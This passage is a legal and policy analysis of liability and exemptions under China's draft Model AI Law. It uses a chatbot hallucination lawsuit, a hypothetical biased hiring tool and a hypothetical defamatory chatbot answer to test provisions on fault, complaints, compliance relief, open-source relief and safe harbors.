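The court treated the chatbot as a service and applied ordinary fault liability instead of product liability. It reasoned that such a service has no specific purpose or workable quality standard, that information is not usually highly dangerous, and that providers cannot sufficiently foresee or control each answer. It also feared that no-fault liability would hold back the industry.

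The court then said that a provider must strictly screen out illegal content, warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and use the industry's usual methods to improve accuracy. The company had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents before answering. The court found no fault, no proof of loss, and no sign that the false answer had affected the user's application. It dismissed the claim in January 2026, and neither side appealed.

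Presumed fault would not have changed the result, because the company had already shown its precautions and the user would still have failed to prove loss or causation. Article 66 would also have required a breach of duty, and a wrong answer does not in itself breach version 1.0.

The burden of proof could matter in a closer case, where outsiders cannot see a provider's efforts as easily as they can see warnings on a screen. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, commented that under the judgment a provider is at fault as soon as its system generates illegal content, but owes only reasonable efforts to ensure accuracy. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG already advises providers to keep compliance records ready for litigation, including incident logs and old versions of their warnings.

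### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a woman applies to manage a retailer's warehouse. Software that the retailer licenses from a vendor rejects her within a minute. The vendor trained it on ten years of the retailer's hiring decisions, which mostly favored men, and never tested it for bias. She knows only that she did not get an interview.

A woman who sues the vendor of software that rejected her must, under the ordinary rule, prove that the vendor was careless. She will probably lose unless the court orders it to open its files. Article 37 of the draft would require the vendor, as the provider, to manage input and output data so as to prevent harmful discrimination. Article 66 is ambiguous about who must prove whether the vendor complied, and this could decide her case. If the vendor must prove compliance, she wins on fault because it has no bias test to show. If she must first prove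 a breach, she faces the same difficulty as under the ordinary rule. Either way, she would still have to show that the software rejected her because she is a woman.

Article 66 does not apply to her claim against the retailer, because the retailer is a user. But the retailer handled her personal data, and the PIPL already requires automated decisions to be fair and presumes the handler's fault, so the draft would add little to this claim. It would add more to her claim against the vendor, which may fall outside the PIPL's presumption if it only processed data on the retailer's instructions.

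A rejected job applicant who wins her case might still receive little money, because she cannot easily prove that she would have got the job. In the Supreme People's Court's Guiding Case 185, a resort that rejected an applicant for being from Henan province had to pay 10,000 yuan.

Zhou's article suggests why the vendor might never have run the test. Companies work hard to reduce risks that threaten their reputation or revenue, such as illegal content and privacy leaks, but have much less reason to look for subtle bias, which is expensive to find and rarely causes an outcry.

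### Explanations, complaints and incident notices

Article 36 would let users demand an explanation of how an AI product makes decisions when the product has a major effect on individuals' rights, and complain if the explanation is unreasonable. In the hiring example, however, the user is the retailer, so the rejected woman would have no right to an explanation from the vendor. She would have to rely on Article 24 of the PIPL, which lets her ask the retailer for an explanation and refuse a decision made by automated means alone.

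Article 36 doesn't specify who hears the complaint or what happens if the provider refuses to answer. The Scholars' Draft is clearer, requiring a provider that rejects a person's request to give reasons and allowing the person to sue.

Article 31 would let anyone, including non-users, report unlawful development or provision of AI on the negative list, and would require the AI authority to check the report promptly. Article 32 would let anyone with doubts about such activities ask the authority for clarification. For AI outside the list, Article 51 would require the authority to handle complaints but would not expressly give the complainant a right to an answer. None of these procedures provides compensation, but a complaint could lead to an official finding that the company broke the law, which would help the victim prove the breach in court.

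Article 34's duty to report security incidents can limit harm before anyone sues, for example by prompting people to change a password. The provider must notify users, but not everyone affected. If a hospital's AI supplier leaked patient records, the supplier would have to notify the hospital under Article 34, while the patients would depend on the PIPL's separate duty to notify individuals of data leaks.

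### Group suits, end users and whistleblowers

Many AI harms are too small to justify a lawsuit. Xu Wei calls this "large-scale micro-infringement" and doubts that private damages can deter it without administrative penalties. Article 67 offers another route by allowing prosecutors, consumer organizations designated by law and bodies chosen by the AI authority to sue a provider that breaks the law and infringes the rights of many people.

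This clause is taken almost word for word from Article 70 of the PIPL, with the AI authority replacing the internet regulator. It covers only AI that was "provided" unlawfully, so it doesn't seem to apply to those who only develop AI, even though Article 66 makes developers liable. It also doesn't specify whether the victims would receive any money.

Zhou and colleagues present version 3.0's end-user rights and whistleblower protection as signs of a growing concern with fair procedure, but the summary doesn't describe how either would work. The definition of a user that Liu and Ma quote from version 3.0 is the same as in version 1.0, so the new rights may still not cover people like the rejected applicant. Whistleblower protection could help her more, because an employee of the vendor would know that nobody had tested the software for bias.

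## Exemptions and safe harbors

The Model AI Law offers companies several ways to avoid or reduce liability. Those in version 1.0 apply mainly to state penalties. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 added relief that may also reduce what victims can claim.

| Device | Who qualifies | Condition | Liability it lifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of minor violations (1.0, Article 55) | Developers, providers and users | The violation is on the AI authority's list | Administrative penalties |
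| Promise to correct (1.0, Article 54) | Developers and providers called in over a risk or incident | Correction by a deadline and effective prevention of harm | Suspension only |
| Regulatory sandbox (1.0, Article 56) | Developers and providers admitted to a supervised trial | Left to the AI authority | Not specified |
| Compliance relief (1.0, Article 69) | Developers and providers | Their compliance program passes an evaluation | Administrative penalties, and possibly prosecution |
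| Due-diligence exemption (2.0) | Someone who carried out their duties with proper care | No details in Zhou's account | Not specified |
| Open-source relief (2.0) | Those who offer AI free and open source | "Certain conditions" | Not specified |
| Safe harbor (3.0) | Providers of generative AI | No details in the drafters' summary | Probably civil liability |

### Minor violations and promises to correct

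Article 55 would require the AI authority to draw up a list of minor violations that officials would address through criticism, interviews and meetings instead of penalties. Article 33 of the Administrative Penalty Law already bars agencies from punishing a minor violation that caused no harm and that the offender promptly corrected. It also lets them spare a first offender who caused only slight harm and promptly corrected the violation.

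The list would therefore add predictability more than leniency. A company could look up whether a filing that is three days late counts as minor, instead of depending on an official's judgment. This would help small companies most. Cheng Ying, of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, reports in the symposium *人工智能法* that small and medium-sized AI companies generally know little about the current rules. Cheng warns that treating every company alike can favor large ones.

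Article 55 doesn't specify whether a company must also correct a listed violation promptly, but it requires the list to be "in accordance with the law", which probably means the conditions of Article 33 apply. Article 65 puts violations on a company's credit record whether or not a penalty follows, so a company could avoid even a warning and still have a public entry on its record.

The promise to correct under Article 54 is narrower. When regulators call in a developer or provider, they can demand corrections, an explanation of how the company manages the system, and a compliance audit by an outside firm. Making the promise doesn't protect a company from fines or lawsuits, and the AI authority can still suspend the activity if it thinks harm may follow.

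### The sandbox

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try out a product under a regulator's supervision, with some rules relaxed. Article 56 would require the AI authority to set up sandboxes and publish the entry conditions, the procedure, and the "liability reduction mechanisms" for participants. The article leaves the content of all three to the authority.

The authority could fairly easily promise not to fine a participant that follows the agreed plan, but it would find it much harder to take away the rights of someone the trial injures. Under China's Legislation Law, only a national statute can set the basic rules of civil liability or define crimes, and a vague reference to "liability reduction" is a weak basis for an agency to override either. The EU's AI Act expressly exempts participants who follow the plan in good faith from administrative fines but keeps them liable for damage to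 third parties. Article 56 would benefit from a similar sentence.

### Compliance instead of punishment

Article 69 contains the most generous exemption in version 1.0. Its first paragraph covers a developer or provider that faces administrative liability for breaking the law. If the company's compliance program then passes an evaluation, the authority must treat the breach as minor and exempt the company from punishment. The article doesn't specify who carries out the evaluation, what standard applies, or whether the program must have existed before the breach.

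Article 69 also sets no limit on how serious the breach may be. The provider of the leaking health chatbot could not rely on Article 33 of the Administrative Penalty Law, because the harm was more than slight. Under Article 69, however, it could avoid even a 400 million yuan fine by building a compliance program after the investigation began and passing the evaluation. It might also keep its profits from the breach, because Chinese law classes the confiscation of illegal gains as a penalty.

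Article 69 also uses the words "in accordance with the law", but it would add very little if they preserved the limits of Article 33, as one could argue they do. There would be no reason to tell the authority to *treat* a breach as minor if it had to be minor already.

As written, Article 69 seriously weakens the fines. A company that expects to avoid a fine by setting up a compliance program after it is caught has little reason to set one up earlier. Nothing prevents it from using the exemption more than once.

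The idea still has some merit, because a demanding evaluation might repair a badly run system, which a fine doesn't do. Cheng favors combining supervision during development with lenient treatment for companies that comply afterwards. Wang and colleagues, several of whom helped draft the law, present its compliance exemptions as a way to let developers innovate without a "disproportionate fear of punitive actions". Article 69 also doesn't affect compensation, so the patients could still sue under Article 66.

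Leniency could also encourage companies to report incidents they might otherwise hide. Article 69 doesn't require reporting, though, so a company that concealed a leak for a year would qualify for leniency on the same terms as one that reported it the same day.

These arguments support reducing the fine more than waiving it. The drafters could keep most of the benefit by limiting full exemption to first breaches that are not serious and that the company has reported, and by always confiscating illegal gains.

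### Avoiding prosecution

The second paragraph of Article 69 covers crimes. It would place offenders in the "corporate compliance reform pilot", a program for companies that agree to reform themselves. If a company's reforms pass evaluation, the prosecutor *may* decline to approve an arrest, decline to prosecute, or recommend a lighter sentence. This gives the prosecutor discretion that the AI authority lacks under the first paragraph. The reference to arrest suggests that managers could benefit too, since only individuals can be arrested.

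Chinese prosecutors began the pilot in 2020 and extended it nationwide in 2022. A suspected company committed to a compliance program, outside assessors checked the results, and the prosecutor considered their report. The pilot relied largely on prosecutors' existing power under the Criminal Procedure Law not to prosecute minor crimes.

It is unclear how much of this reform prosecutors still apply in late 2026. The drafting is weak here because it makes a permanent statute depend on a temporary pilot, and the reference loses its meaning once the pilot ends. Prosecutors would then rely on their ordinary discretion over minor crimes, and the promise of leniency for more serious ones would have no clear legal basis.

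The Scholars' Draft also has a compliance exemption. Zhang Linghan, its lead author, explains in the symposium that it could relieve compliant developers, providers and users of administrative and criminal liability. The first paragraph of Article 69 leaves out users. In Zhang's account, the draft's exemption does not extend to civil liability, and neither does Article 69.

### Due diligence and open source

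Zhou Hui gives a broadly economic reason for the two exemptions added in version 2.0. Zhou argues that an AI law should remove obstacles to development and tolerate some errors in the use of new technology, so its liability chapter should support development as well as punish breaches. Zhou also argues that relief for providers of free, open-source AI would create a more relaxed environment for open-source work and other innovation.

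Zhou doesn't specify how much care the due-diligence exemption (尽职免责) requires or which kind of liability it lifts. In Chinese policy documents, the term often means protecting individuals, such as loan officers or managers of state funds who followed proper procedure on a project that failed. The exemption could therefore protect a company, its staff or both.

If the exemption protects companies, it may add little, because under Article 66 a company that proves it was not at fault already owes no compensation. Under Article 33 of the Administrative Penalty Law, an offender with enough evidence to prove it was not at fault also avoids a penalty, unless another law or administrative regulation provides otherwise. The exemption would change results only if it required less care than these rules do, or let a company rely on a checklist of completed duties when a court might have expected more.

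The open-source relief addresses a problem of control: anyone can download an open model, change it and run it on their own computers, where the original developer cannot monitor or stop them. Han Xuzhi, a law professor at East China University of Political Science and Law, gives this as the reason to go further than Zhou. Han's contribution to the symposium would exclude free open-source provision from the AI law altogether, along with pure scientific research and personal or household use. Zhang says the Scholars' Draft also exempts research and free open-source AI. When a company builds on someone else's foundation model, that company would bear the liability, while the model's provider would owe only an appropriate duty of care.

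China's current system already has open-source and research exemptions, according to a *Science* paper by researchers led by a Tongji University team, described in Xinhua's *China's emerging AI regulation fosters open, safe AI future* (2025). The exemptions cover releasing a model on platforms such as GitHub or Hugging Face and using one solely for academic purposes.

A developer's lack of control over how others use its model is a good reason to limit its liability for their misuse, but not for its own conduct before release, when it has its last chance to fix the model. Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation* notes that openness can make misuse easier and central safeguards harder to apply. It cites a Cisco study in which a DeepSeek model blocked none of the harmful prompts, while OpenAI's GPT-4o blocked 86%. It would be sensible to grant relief only if the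 developer tested the model and disclosed its known dangers.

The relief should also not extend to commercial services that companies build on free models. Just Security describes a Hangzhou Internet Court case about a platform that offered small add-ons for an image model, which users used to generate pictures of Ultraman. The court held the operator liable for contributing to copyright infringement. The operator had adapted an open-source model for particular uses, served the public directly and profited from the images, so the court expected it to know more about what its users were producing. On that reasoning, a company could not escape liability just because its paid service used a free model.

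### The safe harbor for generative AI

Zhou and colleagues describe the safe harbor in version 3.0 as a way to balance innovation with accountability, particularly where causation is uncertain or many parties share responsibility. Their summary doesn't state what a provider must do to qualify. Days after the launch of version 3.0, MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025) reported that an updated academic proposal would strengthen the safe harbor for generative AI providers' "infringement liability". The date and content fit version 3.0, and "infringement liability" suggests that the rule concerns civil claims.

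If so, this exemption is the first provision in the draft aimed directly at compensating victims, and its conditions matter more than those of any other exemption. The stated rationale is a little worrying, because uncertain causation and scattered responsibility are what make it hard for victims to sue. Excusing providers for those reasons could leave victims with nobody to pay them.

The best-known safe harbor in Chinese law is the notice rule for online platforms in the Civil Code. If a platform's user infringes someone's rights, Article 1195 lets that person send the platform a notice with preliminary evidence and their real identity. The platform must pass the notice on to the user and promptly take "necessary measures", such as deleting the content or blocking access to it. If it fails to act, it shares liability with the user for the additional harm that follows. Article 1196 lets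 the user object. Even without a notice, Article 1197 makes the platform jointly liable if it knew or should have known of the infringement and did nothing.

Cheng wants a "notice and delete" safe harbor of this kind for AI. The supply chain has grown to include data suppliers, model makers, app companies and distributors, and legislation tends to put liability on the service provider at the end of it. Cheng argues that this provider has little control, so making it carry all the liability discourages innovation and investment. Cheng would also divide liability between foundation models and the companies that build on them, exempt open-source models, and define what users are liable for.

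### A defamatory answer that comes back

Suppose a chatbot falsely tells people who ask about a dentist that she lost her license for fraud. She sends the provider a copy of her valid license, and the provider deletes the conversation she complained about. Two weeks later, a patient words the question differently and gets the same answer.

Deletion works on a platform because the harmful post is stored in one place. A chatbot produces its answer afresh each time, so deleting an old conversation does nothing about the next one. The provider has several other options:

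- If the chatbot found the claim on a web page, the provider can remove that page from the sources it searches.
- It can filter answers that link the dentist's name to fraud. This is quick, but a new wording may get through.
- It can stop the chatbot from discussing her at all, which also hides accurate information and may affect other people with the same name.
- It can retrain or edit the model. This goes closest to the cause, but it costs more, may change other answers, and still may not work completely.

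Xiong Qi (2025), in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*, proposes that when a particular prompt reliably reproduces content that infringes copyright, necessary measures can include changing the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The same test would suit the dentist's case. If ordinary questions about her keep producing the fraud claim, a filter that catches only one wording is not enough. But the provider has probably done what the law can reasonably require if, despite careful work, the claim reappears once in many thousands of answers.

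An app company that rents its model usually cannot change the parameters. It can filter answers and correct its own sources, but it would have to pass the notice to the model's developer for any change to the model itself. Article 1195 was not written for this arrangement and doesn't require the company to forward the notice to the developer, but an AI law could easily add that requirement.

The notice rule also assumes that a user posted the content. Here the patient only asked a question, and the chatbot alone made the accusation. The main objection to Cheng's proposal is therefore that the provider is not a neutral host, because the answer is its own output. China's 2023 rules on generative AI support the objection by giving providers the responsibilities of a producer of online content. Xiong disagrees, arguing that generative AI platforms still count as network service providers under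 existing law, so courts should apply the platform rules by analogy.

The analogy fits the Ultraman case, where users set out to make the images and the court treated the platform as a contributor. It fits the dentist's case badly because no user could share liability with the provider, and nobody could object under Article 1196 if a dishonest dentist sent a notice to hide a real fraud conviction. The provider would have to judge the evidence alone, and might find it easiest to delete whatever anyone complains about.

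The provider might point to the Hangzhou hallucination case, where the chatbot's promise did not bind the company. But a company can still be responsible for harm from a product it runs, even if it isn't bound by a promise it never meant to make. The user in that case had corrected the chatbot in the conversation, but such a correction would not normally meet Article 1195's notice requirements because it rarely includes proof of identity. Providers should still offer a simple way to turn a correction into a proper complaint, because few people know that arguing with a chatbot has no legal effect.

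The SPC Opinions also address notices about generative AI, but they cannot create an exemption that the Civil Code lacks. Cheng's argument is strong under the Opinions' general test of fault before the dentist complains, because no provider can check every possible statement about every person. The complaint makes the argument much weaker, because the provider then knows the exact falsehood and can test for it.

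Under Article 66, the provider must also prove that it was not at fault for the harm that occurred before the notice. A safe harbor that excused all of that harm would protect providers too much. A provider that had never tested its chatbot for false accusations would be as safe as one that had, and the dentist would bear the loss of every patient who left before she found out about the accusation.

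Huang Yuye and Yang Yinan (2024) show how to avoid this in their copyright proposal, *论生成式人工智能版权侵权"双阶"避风港规则的构建*. To qualify for protection from liability for its outputs, a provider would have to handle complaints and filter on request. It would also have to take precautions in advance, such as removing duplicate works from its data, reducing the model's tendency to memorize them, and countering users who try to extract them. For defamation, the equivalent would be testing the chatbot on questions about real people and making it check a source before accusing anyone of a crime.
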